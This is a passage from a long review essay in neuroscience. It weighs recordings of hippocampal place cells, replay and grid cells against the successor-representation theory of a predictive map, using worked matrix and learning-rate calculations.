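The best evidence that hippocampal cells come to anticipate something is *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus* (2026), in which Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues studied seven mice over several weeks. They injected the mice with a gene that makes CA1 neurons glow when active, and filmed the neurons through a miniature microscope on each mouse's head. The mice worked in a small box with a touchscreen at one end and a drinking port at the other. In each trial the mouse touched a lit square, waited a few seconds and went to the back of the box. Two squares then appeared, and it had to touch the one that had not been lit before. If it chose correctly, it could run to the port for milkshake.

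Whenever a mouse got good at the task, the experimenters lengthened the delay from two seconds to four, and later to six. Performance therefore rose and fell over the weeks while experience only increased, so the experimenters could separate the effects of the two. On average, 8.5% of the cells in a session responded to the reward. That proportion fell over the sessions and depended only weakly on how well the mouse was performing. Over the same period, a growing proportion of cells responded to touching the screen or to the run from the screen to the port.

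These trends could have come from different cells dropping in and out, so Yaghoubi and colleagues also followed individual neurons. They tracked 1,814 across sessions in six of the mice and classed 225 as reward cells. In 47 of these, peak firing moved earlier in the trial from session to session. Chance would have produced about 11 such cells, and the number that moved later was no higher than chance. Twenty-eight of the 47 cells moved so far that they counted as screen or approach cells in later sessions, firing when the mouse touched the screen or ran to the port instead of while it drank.

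Tracking the same cell for weeks is difficult, and a series of misidentified cells might look like one cell whose firing shifted. To test this, Yaghoubi and colleagues swapped tracked cells for neighbouring ones in some sessions. The more sessions they corrupted, the weaker the shift became, which suggests that it depended on following the right cells. But most reward cells showed no reliable shift, and many cells of all kinds became less active, so shifting cells explain only part of the fall in the number of reward cells.

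### A model that predicts reward

Yaghoubi and colleagues compared this pattern with the behaviour of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which at first respond to a reward and later respond to the cue that announces it. Temporal difference learning explains the dopamine pattern if the corrections apply to an estimate of value instead of future visits. The error after each step is then

δ = R + g·V(next state) − V(current state)

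The model treats the run from screen to port as a row of states, with a reward of 1 on leaving state 7 and g = 0.95. At first every value is zero, so the only error is at state 7, where it is 1. Suppose for simplicity that each state has its own stored value. Once V has risen to 1 at state 7, the reward there no longer produces an error. But the step from state 6 to state 7 now produces an error of 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, because the agent moves from a state with no value to one with a high value. With practice, the error moves back towards the screen.

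In the full model, 1,000 simulated place cells with bell-shaped fields estimate value, and the error adjusts both how much each cell contributes and where its field is centred. A positive error pulls the fields of cells that signal high value towards the state where the error occurs. The fields first gather at the reward, then shift backward as the error moves to earlier states. This matches the recordings, in which a disproportionate number of fields were initially at the reward site. When the discount factor is below about 0.1, the fields gather at the reward and stay there, because very little of each state's value carries over to the state before it.

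This is good evidence that place cells change as an animal learns to predict reward, but the SR predicts something else, because M does not include reward. If the mouse stopped liking the milkshake but kept making the same moves, M would not change, whereas the error in Yaghoubi and colleagues' model would change at once.

The SR also differs from the recordings in its details. In the SR table, a cell's field always peaks at its own state, so the field of a cell at the reward can grow a long tail towards the screen, but its peak stays at the reward. Versions of the SR built on broad, overlapping inputs can shift their fields backward. But as Yaghoubi and colleagues point out, these versions tend to keep or increase the number of fields at the reward, whereas that number fell in the mice.

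The spatial replies do not explain these recordings well either. The box never changed, so boundaries cannot explain the shift. Differences in running speed before the reward did not account for the decline in reward cells, and a change of speed would not make a cell that fires at the port start firing at the screen on the other side of the box. If a spatial map gave extra cells to rewarded places, the crowding should last. To fit the data, the map's reward signal would have to move to earlier and earlier places, which would make it a prediction of reward. A spatial theorist could accept this, because even in the model each place cell's firing is still a bell-shaped function of position, whose centre moves. On that reading, the mouse has a map of the box, and the map's cells shift their firing to the places where it is most useful for predicting the milkshake.

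### When the reward moves

If an experimenter moves only the reward, a cell tied to a place should keep firing in the same location, while a cell tied to the reward should shift its firing with the reward. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, tested this with 11 mice that ran in place through a 450 cm virtual corridor. The mice got sugar water by licking in an unmarked 50 cm zone, which the experimenters moved partway through the session on certain days.

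About 21% of the place cells kept their fields at the same point in the corridor after the reward moved. Another 16% or so kept the same position relative to the reward, including some that fired more than 50 cm away from it. The share of reward-relative cells grew from 14% at the first move to 19% at the last. Mice slow down as they approach a reward, so speed could plausibly explain this firing. To test this, Sosa and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included speed, acceleration and licking. Among the reward-relative cells the model could fit well, position relative to the reward was the best single predictor for 33% and speed for 21%. So speed explains some of these cells but not all of them.

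The SR has trouble explaining this result. The mice ran the same way down the same corridor wherever the reward was, so the order of places did not change. Expected visits changed only because the mice slowed down in different spots, which should matter mainly near the reward. Yet fields far from the reward moved too. The SR also holds that a new reward site affects place fields only by changing the animal's behaviour, so behaviour should change first. Sosa and colleagues found that the reward-relative cells often switched before the mice changed their licking or running. The theory could treat "100 cm before the reward" as a state, but then the choice of states would provide most of the explanation. More of the reward-relative fields came after the start of the reward zone than before it, so the cells cannot all be anticipating the reward.

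A map with two reference points fits better. Qian, Li and Magee (2025), in *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1*, found that when mice were in a familiar environment, roughly as many place cells were tied to a goal as to locations. Single CA1 neurons received both kinds of input, and the balance between them was related to which reference point the cell used. Goals can also affect a map without any prediction of visits. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded from rats crossing a maze of hexagonal platforms. A typical cell fired most when the rat was heading towards a particular point. Across the population, these points centred near the goal, and they moved towards a new goal when the experimenters changed it. Such a map indicates which way to go, and direction is a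 spatial quantity.

### Routes through a changing maze

Behaviour provides another test, because an animal relying on an out-of-date table should make characteristic mistakes. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested nine rats in a square maze of 100 removable tiles with a hidden goal, and 18 people in a virtual copy. They removed tiles to block the direct route and changed the layout every ten trials, for 25 layouts in total.

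They compared the routes with those of three learning programs. One stored only how good each action had been in the past, another learned which tiles connected and searched ahead for the best route, and the third used the SR. The SR program best matched the routes in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The searching program found the goal most often, but its routes were less like the animals'. People's routes were more like the searching program's during their first five trials on a new layout and more like the SR program's afterwards.

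de Cothi and colleagues did not record from any neurons, so these results concern how animals choose routes, not what place cells map. None of the three programs worked from straight-line distances or directions either. A rat with an accurate map of space, a cautious temperament and some old habits might take similar routes, and the real rats did spend more time along the edges of the maze than the people did. The study counts against the idea that animals always compute the best route from an up-to-date model of the maze, but a spatial map does not have to work that way.

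### Four dots and the human brain

An experimenter can remove walls, running and rewarded places by keeping the subject still. Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, showed 35 people four dots in quick succession while they kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. The order was fixed for each person but differed between people, so it did not follow from the layout. After hundreds of repetitions, the experimenters sometimes showed only one of the dots and measured brain activity with a scanner.

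When people saw only the second dot, the part of the primary visual cortex that handles the third dot's location became active, but the part for the first dot's location did not respond in the same way. Activity in the hippocampus also resembled the patterns for upcoming locations more than those for earlier ones. Distance on the screen cannot explain this difference between upcoming and earlier locations. Of all the findings here, this one is the hardest for defenders of the spatial account to answer.

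The experiment is weaker support for the SR in particular. Ekman and colleagues compared the SR with a model in which each dot triggers recall of all the others, and the SR fitted activity in the visual cortex better (p = 0.028, without correction for multiple tests). But the average discount factor they estimated was only 0.14, so the response shrinks to about a seventh with each further step into the future. At that rate, the SR is hard to distinguish from a simple expectation of the next dot. In the hippocampus, a further analysis found activity that faded with distance in the sequence towards both the past and the future, whereas a row of M for a one-way sequence covers only the future. A scanner also averages over many neurons, so the experiment cannot show whether the cells involved were place cells, or what those cells do when a person walks across a room.

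## Which recordings favour a map of space?

Most experiments that seem to support the predictive account changed the animal's likely future along with the layout, the reward or the animal's behaviour. Duvelle and colleagues changed which boxes a rat could reach and kept almost everything else the same. The place cells kept firing in the same places. This is the best single piece of evidence that place cells map space, but how much it rules out depends on how far ahead a predictive map would predict.

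### Locking doors without moving walls

Each of the four boxes was 60 cm square, and the doors between them stayed shut unless a rat pushed them. The locks were small pieces of metal that slotted in at the top of a door, where a rat could see them only by rearing up. A rat that didn't rear up would therefore find out that a door was locked only by pushing it.

Five rats learned a task in which a bell rang at one of the boxes and the experimenter threw cereal into that box. The rat searched the box for at least half a minute before the next bell. A session had 12 of these trials and lasted about 23 minutes. On a recording day, the rats did two sessions with every door open, two with the doors altered, and one with every door open again. In 19 of these five-session sequences the experimenters locked one door from both sides, and in the other 11 they made all four doors one-way. They recorded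 261 place cells in CA1 in the locked-door sequences and 161 in the one-way sequences, though they may have counted some cells more than once.

Stable firing would be weak evidence for a map of space if the rats had not noticed the locks. Duvelle and colleagues found that the rats pushed all the doors equally often in the first two sessions but pushed the locked ones less in the third, starting in the first quarter of that session. The rats never completely stopped pushing the locked doors. In the fifth session they still tended to avoid doors that had been locked earlier, so they remembered which ones. The evidence that they planned detours is weaker, because the first door they pushed after a bell was on the shortest route significantly more often than chance in only some conditions.

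A rat heading for a bell runs fast and fairly straight, and a locked door changes its route. Speed and direction both affect place cells, so comparing all the firing could have shown changes caused only by different movements. Duvelle and colleagues therefore based most of their analysis on foraging. They counted a visit to a box as foraging if the rat travelled more than 120 cm and covered more than a fifth of the floor, and they left out the moments around each door push.

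This choice is fair to the predictive account as Stachenfeld and colleagues present it. In their model, a cell's firing at a spot depends on the average future from that spot, whatever the rat is doing. A defender could answer that "foraging in box 1" and "leaving box 1" are different states. A lock would then matter less to a foraging rat's expected visits, because the rat will mostly stay in its box for a while.

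### Stable fields and an odd p-value

Duvelle and colleagues mapped each cell's firing rate across the floor in each session. They then measured how well the maps correlated between the first and second sessions, when nothing changed, and between the second and third, when the doors changed. If place cells track expected visits, the second correlation should be lower.

The text of the paper reports no difference, but Duvelle and colleagues' table of statistics gives F(1, 509) = 6.0 and p = 0.015, which would normally count as significant. The table gives the same numbers for the one-way doors, where they cannot be right. F(1, 509) requires 511 correlations, and each cell supplies at most two, so the 161 cells from the one-way doors could supply no more than 322. The 261 cells from the locked-door sequences could supply up to 522. The numbers probably belong to those sequences, and someone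 copied them into the row for the one-way doors by mistake.

That leaves a probable difference in the locked-door sequences, but neither the text nor the table gives its direction. Other measures suggest that the maps were more alike when the door changed. An index of changes in firing rate was significantly lower between the second and third sessions than between the first and second (p = 0.004). Place fields also shifted less when a door was locked than between the two open sessions. Perhaps the cells' firing was still stabilising early in the day. If the correlations followed the same pattern, their p-value doesn't support the predictive account, which requires the maps to be less alike when the door changes.

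Individual cells were stable too. Of the 56 cells with a field within 25 cm of a locked door, three changed in a way that followed the lock. Of all 261 cells, 13 did so, and at least as many changed between the two open sessions. The number, size and firing rates of the fields stayed about the same.

In nine of the locked-door sequences, the experimenters recorded enough cells at once to work out from their spikes which quarter of which box the rat was in. Maps from a session with the door open worked about as well after the door was locked. This analysis included travelling as well as foraging, so the maps' stability is not simply a result of leaving out the travelling.

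The result is still limited, because most place fields near a door stopped at it even when it was unlocked. In the worked example of the four boxes, the largest effect of a lock was to make the cell for box 2 fire much less in box 1. A real cell that already hardly fires on the far side of an unlocked door has little firing there for a lock to reduce.

The two simplest spatial models also fit these data poorly. The straight-line model predicts that a field near a door will extend into the next box, but most fields did not. Like the SR, the path-length model predicts that locking a door will reduce firing across it, so the stable fields are evidence against both. The results fit better with a map in which a closed door is a wall, locked or unlocked.

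### Boundary cells

In the boundary model, place cells form a map of space. Some neurons, called boundary vector cells, fire when there is a wall at a certain distance in a certain compass direction, for example 10 cm to the north. In the model, a place cell adds up the input from several of these neurons and fires where they are active together. Locking a door moves no walls, so the model predicts that place cells will keep their firing fields unchanged.

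A new barrier adds a wall, which could account for the changes in the detour maze. The added wall also explains why some cells gain a second field. A cell that fires just south of the room's north wall may now also fire just south of the new one. The SR does not by itself explain the second field. In the simulations in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, a predictive map reproduces this doubling only when some of the place cells that feed into it have already doubled their fields.

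But one prediction of the boundary model failed in the four-box maze. The boxes had the same shape, so a cell driven only by walls should have fired at the same spot in each. Earlier experiments with four identical compartments side by side had found this repetition, with a typical correlation above 0.5 between a cell's maps of different compartments. In Duvelle and colleagues' maze the median was 0.10. Duvelle (2020), in a Twitter thread about the results, preferred the explanation that the doors helped the cells tell the boxes apart. In the earlier mazes the rat entered every compartment from the same side, whereas each of the four boxes had its doors in a different pair of walls. Smells or visible landmarks in the room could also have helped. The boundary model therefore explains how place fields respond to barriers better than it explains how the hippocampus identifies a room.

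Place fields sometimes change when an animal's route changes. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* reports strong remapping after animals on a track had to take a new detour. But a detour also adds new ground and new turns, so it doesn't separate the effect of the animal's future from that of its surroundings, as a hidden lock does.

Another experiment changed the layout but kept the connections. *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* (Dabaghian, Brandt and Frank, 2014) describes rats running in near-darkness on a track that the experimenters could bend into different shapes. The place cells' firing matched the order of places along the track better than the track's shape on the floor. This is evidence against a map with fixed straight-line distances, but it does not favour the SR over path length, since bending a track changes neither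 the route nor the order of visits. Together with the locked-door experiment, this result suggests that a place field is tied to a particular stretch of track or floor and can stay there when either the overall shape or the connections change.

O'Keefe and Krupic made a broader case for spatial coding in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* (2021). Many researchers have reported hippocampal cells that respond to objects, other animals, rewards or the passage of time. O'Keefe and Krupic argue that many of these experiments presented the stimulus in only one place, so a cell that responded to an object only in that place would have seemed to respond to the object anywhere. When experimenters tried several places, the response almost always depended on where the animal was. This supports the view that the hippocampus uses space as a framework for storing other information.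 It is weaker evidence against the predictive account, because expected future visits also depend on where the animal is.

### Replays that go round barriers

If place fields don't show which doors are open, the hippocampus might still hold that information in another form. When a rat pauses, its place cells often fire in a rapid sequence, called a replay, that traces a path through the room. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, tested whether these paths adapt to new obstacles.

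Widloski and Foster's rats looked for chocolate milk in a 90 cm square arena with nine wells. Within a session, the milk was in the same "home" well on every other trial and in an unpredictable well on the rest. Between sessions, the experimenters changed the home well and rearranged six barriers made of thin transparent rods, which fitted into 12 slots and allowed 924 arrangements. A rat went through as many as 94 sessions. Widloski and Foster recorded from four rats and had enough cells to study replay in three.

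They gave each replay a high score if its path ran alongside nearby barriers and a low score if it ran into them. They then scored the same replays against the other 923 possible barrier arrangements. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the replays fitted the real arrangement better than at least 95% of the alternatives. The fit appeared early in a session. A rat was also more likely to visit the home well after a replay that ended there.

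Most place fields stayed in the same place. When Widloski and Foster compared each cell's maps from neighbouring sessions, 58% of the 2,887 comparisons met their criterion for stability, a correlation higher than 95% of those between randomly paired cells. The cells did not remap wholesale, but 42% of comparisons fell short, which is a large share. Widloski and Foster think the 42% is probably too high, because barriers turn open floor into corridors, where cells often start to prefer one running direction.

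The unstable cells changed mainly where barriers had moved. On days with three sessions, their old firing patterns tended to return when nearby barriers were put back. Widloski and Foster take this to mean that the cells respond to barriers as local features. The SR predicts much the same result, because putting a barrier back also restores the old routes around it. These cells were slow to settle within a session, which would also fit an SR table that the rat has to relearn.

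The stable cells are harder for the SR to explain. When Widloski and Foster analysed these cells alone, the timing of their firing during pauses still reflected the barriers. Cells with fields on opposite sides of a barrier fired further apart in time than cells with open floor between their fields. The hippocampus therefore had information about the open routes that could not be seen in the locations where these cells fired. Widloski and Foster suggest that the connections between place cells could store this information, changing while the fields stay the same. In their simulation of such a network, connections left over from earlier arrangements let a few replays pass straight through a barrier, as happened in the rats.

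Replay is good evidence that the hippocampus represents possible futures, but in Carvalho and colleagues' terms, it is more like running a predictive model forward than reading off a stored predictive representation. A map of places with adjustable connections can account for both changing replays and stable fields. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that ripples, bursts of fast electrical activity that often accompany replay, occurred when the replayed path crossed certain patches of floor. These patches also adapted to new barriers, which is a further sign of this flexibility.

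Replay may also help to create new place fields. In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from a four-room maze with lockable doors and the same order of open and locked sessions. Some cells fired outside their usual fields while the rat sat at a locked door, and these cells were more likely to gain a new field somewhere afterwards. This need not conflict with the stability that Duvelle and colleagues found, because some fields come and go even when the doors stay open. But the recordings had too few cells to decode replay, so Bakermans and colleagues used the out-of-place spikes as a stand-in for it, and they call the result suggestive. A loosely tuned cell might be more likely both to fire outside its usual fields and to gain a new one, for reasons unrelated to the door.

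### Could the SR be too slow to show?

The predictive account could still be right if place cells learn the SR too slowly for two sessions with a locked door to be enough. We can use the learning rule to estimate how slow the learning would have to be.

In the example with g = 0.5, the entry M(1,2) is 0.33 while all the doors are open. Suppose the door between boxes 1 and 2 is now locked, and the rat leaves box 1 ten times through its other door. This is a plausible number for two sessions, since each box was the goal three times per session and rats also passed through boxes on the way to others. Each departure moves the entry a little towards 0.08, which is g times the entry for box 2 in the row for box 4 (treated here as fixed at 0.17). After n departures,

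M(1,2) = 0.08 + 0.25 × (1 − η)ⁿ

With η = 0.1, the learning rate that Stachenfeld and colleagues usually used, the entry falls to 0.17, about half its original value, after ten departures. Failed pushes at the locked door would lower it further. With η = 0.01, the entry falls only to 0.31, which would be hard to detect. The defence therefore requires a learning rate well below the usual one.

Duvelle and colleagues point out that the SR reproduces the changes near the barrier in the detour maze, and that those changes arose over a similar length of time. If the SR learns too slowly to register a locked door, it can't explain the detour results either, unless something about a visible barrier speeds up the learning. The boundary model already explains why a visible barrier should make a difference.

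The rats' behaviour is a second difficulty. They started to avoid the locked door within minutes, so a slowly learned SR in CA1 could not have guided them. Other parts of the brain also contribute to choosing a route and may have guided them instead, but that would give the SR a smaller role in choosing routes.

The slow-learning reply makes a new prediction. If an experimenter kept the same door locked for weeks, the place fields should gradually change, whereas under the boundary model they should not. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the SR may describe place cells better in animals with repetitive habits. Their rats heard the bell from a different box each time and had no regular route. Unless each proposal specifies how much time or repetition the change requires, it would only protect the theory, because any negative result could mean that the experiment was too short.

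### A map for a default policy

Piray and Daw (2021) developed a variant of the SR called the default representation. It uses a fixed default policy, such as moving at random, instead of the animal's current habits, and penalises departures from that policy. If every step also carries the same penalty of its own, the default representation equals the SR for the default policy, apart from a constant factor. With the default representation, an animal can work out good routes to a new goal without relearning the whole table.

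This explains why place fields might ignore a change in habits or goals, but not why they would ignore a locked door. A lock changes where a push leads, whatever the policy. M(1,2) fell from 0.33 to 0.04 in the calculation for a rat that pushed its doors at random, which is a natural default policy.

The theory needs another assumption to account for the doors. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and Cheng, 2023) provides one by dividing the default representation into a part for open floor and a part for barriers, and updating the barrier part when the environment changes. The simulated replays then go round moved barriers, as did the replays that Widloski and Foster recorded. If place fields reflect only the open-floor part, they should stay the same when a door is locked. But the simulation is given the new barrier information, so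 it does not explain how a rat would acquire it.

With random movement as the default policy, the open-floor part of the theory predicts practically the same place fields as a map of space. Defending the predictive account this way means giving up its distinctive predictions about place fields, along with its explanation of backward-skewed fields, which depended on the rat's habit of running in a particular direction. The theory could still be a useful account of how the brain plans routes, and recordings of replay could test it there.

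### A predictive map further downstream

The reply with the clearest new prediction places the SR outside CA1. *Unifying Subicular Function* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the subiculum is a predictive map "more than other hippocampal regions". The model starts with ordinary bell-shaped place fields and learns the SR from them, using recorded rodent paths. Rodents like to run along walls and linger in corners, so the model's output cells develop long fields beside walls and fields that cover several corners. Real neurons in the subiculum often have similar fields.

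In the recordings, 40% of subicular cells passed a test for responding to boundaries, compared with 36% of the cells in the SR model and 24% of the place cells used as its input. The 2025 version of the study, *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, also compares the recordings with simulated boundary vector cells, whose pass rate was 59 percentage points higher than that of the real cells. This second comparison is not informative, because the test measures how closely a cell resembles a simulated boundary vector cell, so the simulated cells naturally pass.

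Comparing whole populations is more useful. The researchers divided each firing map into nine squares and measured how similar the squares were. The pattern in the subiculum correlated at 0.90 with the SR model trained on real paths, 0.86 with the same model trained on random walks, and 0.79 with the input place cells. In CA1 the three correlations were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.82, with no significant differences. So in open boxes, adding prediction improved the fit to the subiculum but not to CA1.

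Evidence from skewed fields is less convincing. Between two sessions, subiculum fields near walls tended to shift opposite to the animal's main running direction (a correlation of −0.22, p = 0.004), while the correlation in CA1 was −0.11 and not significant. This does not establish that the regions differ, because a standard test of the difference between the two correlations, with 147 cells in one group and 105 in the other, gives a p-value of about 0.4.

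The 2024 version largely treats place cells as a map of space. If the subiculum calculates expected visits from place cells that already signal location, the place cells are the spatial part of the system. The 2025 version partly reverses this by giving both the subiculum and CA1 a predictive map, with different ranges. The SR fitted the subiculum best with a range of 16 to 20 seconds, and CA1 best with a range of one or two seconds.

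This difference matters in the four-box maze. Suppose a foraging rat moves to another box about once a minute, at random times. With a range of two seconds, only about 3% of its discounted future comes after it leaves its current box. With a range of 20 seconds, 25% does. A locked door should therefore have almost no effect on most of CA1, which is what Duvelle and colleagues found. It should have a much larger effect on the subiculum. Their results are strong evidence against a long-range SR in CA1 but only weak evidence against a short-range one, whose fields would be hard to tell from those of a spatial map anyway.

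An experimenter could test this by recording from both regions while locking the doors. If the subiculum encodes a long-range SR, its firing should change even when the rat's movements within a box stay the same. If subicular cells respond only to walls, their firing should not change, because locking the doors doesn't move any walls.

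## Do grid cells and non-spatial tasks decide the matter?

Grid cells fire at evenly spaced points across the floor, so they seemed at first to strongly support the spatial account. Stachenfeld and colleagues then showed that a predictive map can produce repeating patterns too. Recordings in oddly shaped rooms count against a rigid grid of distances, but a map of path lengths would explain most of them as well as the successor representation does. Tasks built from sounds or pictures show that the same cells can carry other information, but they don't settle what the cells map when a rat crosses a room.

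### A ruler or a summary

The older reading is that grid cells measure movement. An animal that registers its speed and direction can add up its movements to keep track of where it is, even in the dark, a process called path integration. Grid cells would measure the distance covered, with each cell firing again whenever the animal has moved another fixed length along the lattice.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, describe the mechanism for grid cells that most theorists favour. The cells are connected so that only certain patterns of activity are stable, and signals about the animal's velocity move the network from one stable pattern to the next. If so, grid cells should keep the same relations to one another in every environment and whatever the animal is doing, and experimenters have confirmed this. This is good evidence that grid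 cells act as a ruler, because there is no obvious reason why a summary of one room's transitions would keep those relations in the next room.

Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that grid cells summarise the predictive map. For a room with 1,000 locations, M has a million entries, and a rat will have little experience of most of them. Adding a few broad patterns in the right proportions can approximate the whole table and smooth out errors in a partly learned one. They propose that these patterns are the eigenvectors of M, and that each grid cell's firing follows one of them. The patterns would also help with planning. In a space divided by a wall with a doorway, the broadest uneven pattern is positive on one side and negative on the other, so its change of sign marks the doorway.

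### Why the patterns repeat

An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one for each state, that keeps its proportions when M multiplies it. Every number changes by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The four-box maze with all its doors open has these:

| Pattern over boxes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Eigenvalue, g = 0.5 | Eigenvalue, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1 |
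| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

We can check the second pattern at g = 0.5 by multiplying it by the rows of M. The row for box 1 gives 1.17 − 0.17 = 1, and the row for box 2 gives 0.33 − 0.33 = 0. Multiplying by M leaves the pattern unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1.

The patterns are the same for both discount factors because they are also eigenvectors of T. If T multiplies a pattern by λ, M multiplies it by 1/(1 − gλ), as Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) explain in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*. The brain could compress the table by dropping the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues. Dropping the last pattern changes the row for box 1 at g = 0.5 from 1.17, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.33 to 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 and 0.50, which is a crude approximation but keeps the boxes in the same order.

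In a long corridor, the patterns are waves. A rat that steps left or right at random has a T that replaces the number at each position x with the average of its two neighbours. For a wave cos(kx), that average is

½cos(k(x − 1)) + ½cos(k(x + 1)) = cos(k)·cos(kx)

which is the same wave, multiplied by cos(k). Long waves have a small k, so cos(k) is close to 1 and their eigenvalues are the largest.

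This derivation requires only that the corridor is uniform and that the two directions count equally. Any table whose entries depend only on distance, including a table of ordinary bell-shaped place fields, has the same waves as eigenvectors. A repeating pattern in an open room is therefore some evidence that grid cells compress a map, but no evidence that the map is predictive.

The mathematics doesn't favor triangles either. Away from the walls of a large room, waves of the same length have nearly the same eigenvalue whatever their direction, and any sum of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector. One wave makes stripes, two at right angles make a square lattice, and three at 60 degrees to each other make a triangular one. In a rectangular room, the SR's patterns can also have different spacings along the two walls, whereas real grid cells have about the same spacing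 in all directions. Stachenfeld and colleagues cite simulations in which Dordek and colleagues compressed bell-shaped place fields into a few patterns. When they allowed only patterns without negative values, and dropped the usual requirement that the patterns be independent of one another, the spacing evened out and the lattices became more triangular. Excluding negative values is reasonable, since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. But the triangles then come from the constraints, and the place fields in those simulations were purely spatial.

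### Rooms that distort the grid

If grid cells measure distance, their firing patterns should be the same in a room of any shape, but if they reflect the successor representation (SR), the patterns should change with the walls, because walls change where an animal can go next.

Derdikman and colleagues (2009) recorded grid cells in a hairpin maze, a square box divided by partitions into one long corridor that folds back and forth. The lattice broke into pieces that often repeated in every other arm. In an early simulation, Stachenfeld and colleagues found that the SR's patterns in such a maze look like waves along a folded straight track, so a wave two arms long repeats in every second arm. Grid cells that only measured displacement across the floor would have kept their lattice. But the hairpin maze doesn't distinguish the SR from a map of path lengths, because both would represent the maze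 as one long corridor.

Krupic and colleagues moved animals from a square box to a trapezoidal one. The lattice differed between the wide and narrow halves of the trapezoid, and stretching the square's lattice to fit the new shape could not account for the difference. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced the mismatch with eigenvectors. Someone who thinks the lattice is a ruler can answer that walls correct the animal's estimate of its position. The lattice also appears to distort when experimenters stretch or shrink a box. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this distortion is partly an effect of averaging, because the lattice shifts each time the animal nears a wall. A rigid lattice that kept shifting would look warped in a map averaged over a whole session.

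The two readings disagree most directly about grid cells recorded in a pair of rooms joined by a corridor. Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that the cells at first repeated the same pattern in both rooms, but over several days developed one pattern that covered the whole space. They concluded that the cells were tending towards a single regular lattice that could measure distance throughout. Stachenfeld and colleagues reply that the lattices became less regular as they became more global, as the successor representation predicts, because the dividing wall still affects the animal's movements. But their simulation does not explain why the pattern changed, because they started it with patterns for a single room and later lifted the requirement that the two rooms match. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors build up over the long walk between the rooms and spoil the alignment, which fits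 the view that grid cells measure distance.

All three experiments changed the shape of the space. Changing only the animal's habits would be a better test, but it raises a problem for the eigenvector theory. If the rat in the four-box maze goes clockwise nine times out of ten, M turns the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 into 0.86, −0.34, −0.86, 0.34 (at g = 0.5), which is no longer a multiple of the original. The eigenvectors now involve imaginary numbers, and firing rates can't be imaginary. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, who use such patterns to build artificial agents, avoid this problem by averaging each transition with its reverse. In the four boxes, that average is the same as aimless wandering, so the theory no longer predicts that the habit would change the grid, which is the prediction that would most clearly distinguish it from a spatial theory.

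### Networks that grow grid cells

Another approach is to train an artificial network on a task and see whether grid cells appear. If they appear when the task is prediction, they might be for prediction.

Wang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 simulated neurons to predict what an agent would sense next as it moved around a 220 cm square arena. The network received the partly blanked-out current observation and the agent's speed and turning, but never its location. After training, 58 units had grid-like fields and 307 had place-like fields. The place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in young rats. In a simulated hairpin maze, the grid patterns broke up, while the place-like fields kept their centres.

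Wang and colleagues suggest that, to predict, the network has to solve two problems. It has to repair damaged observations by settling on the sensations of a single location, which favours units with a single field. It also has to predict the next observation by updating that location as the agent moves, which favours grid-like units. The network's task was predictive, but the code it learned looks spatial, partly because the observations varied smoothly across the arena, so the layout of the floor was implicit in the data. The network also learned to predict only the next observation, whereas the SR adds up visits far into the future.

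*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes another network trained on self-prediction as "compelled" to develop a structured code that includes grid-like firing. Schaeffer and colleagues had already found reason to doubt a similar claim about path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position from velocity. Most learned to do it to within 10 cm, but few developed anything like a grid cell, even though a single unit above the threshold was enough to count. Whether grids appeared depended on the format in which the network had to report its position. They appeared when each target was a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and only with particular settings, but not when the targets were coordinates or simple bell-shaped bumps. The width of the bump also determined the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that these models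 would probably never have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them.

Wang and colleagues' network avoids the most serious of these problems because it has no place-cell targets, but its grids depend on other choices. In the main model, each neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to, as most real neurons do. Without that rule, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. Allowing each neuron an adjustable baseline removed them all, though place-like units still formed. Ten runs from different random starting points averaged 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19. Wang and colleagues also counted a unit as grid-like if its grid score was above 0.3, or above 0.1 in their sweep of 1,000 settings, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8. Neither kind of network reliably produced the several distinct grid spacings found in a real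 brain. Since the same aim can produce grid cells or none, finding them in a brain is weak evidence about which aim produced them.

### Cells for sounds, signals for birds

Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, used a range of sounds instead of a room. A rat pushed a joystick to raise the pitch of a tone from 2 kHz and had to let go between 15 and 22 kHz. The pitch rose at a different speed on each trial, so the rat could not succeed by timing alone. In CA1, 40% of 2,208 recorded cells changed their firing during the task, as did 51% of 1,164 cells in the entorhinal cortex. Some fired around a particular pitch however long the tone took to reach it, much as a place cell fires at a particular spot. The cells involved included a quarter of the place cells and a third of the grid cells that the researchers had identified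 while the rats foraged in a box.

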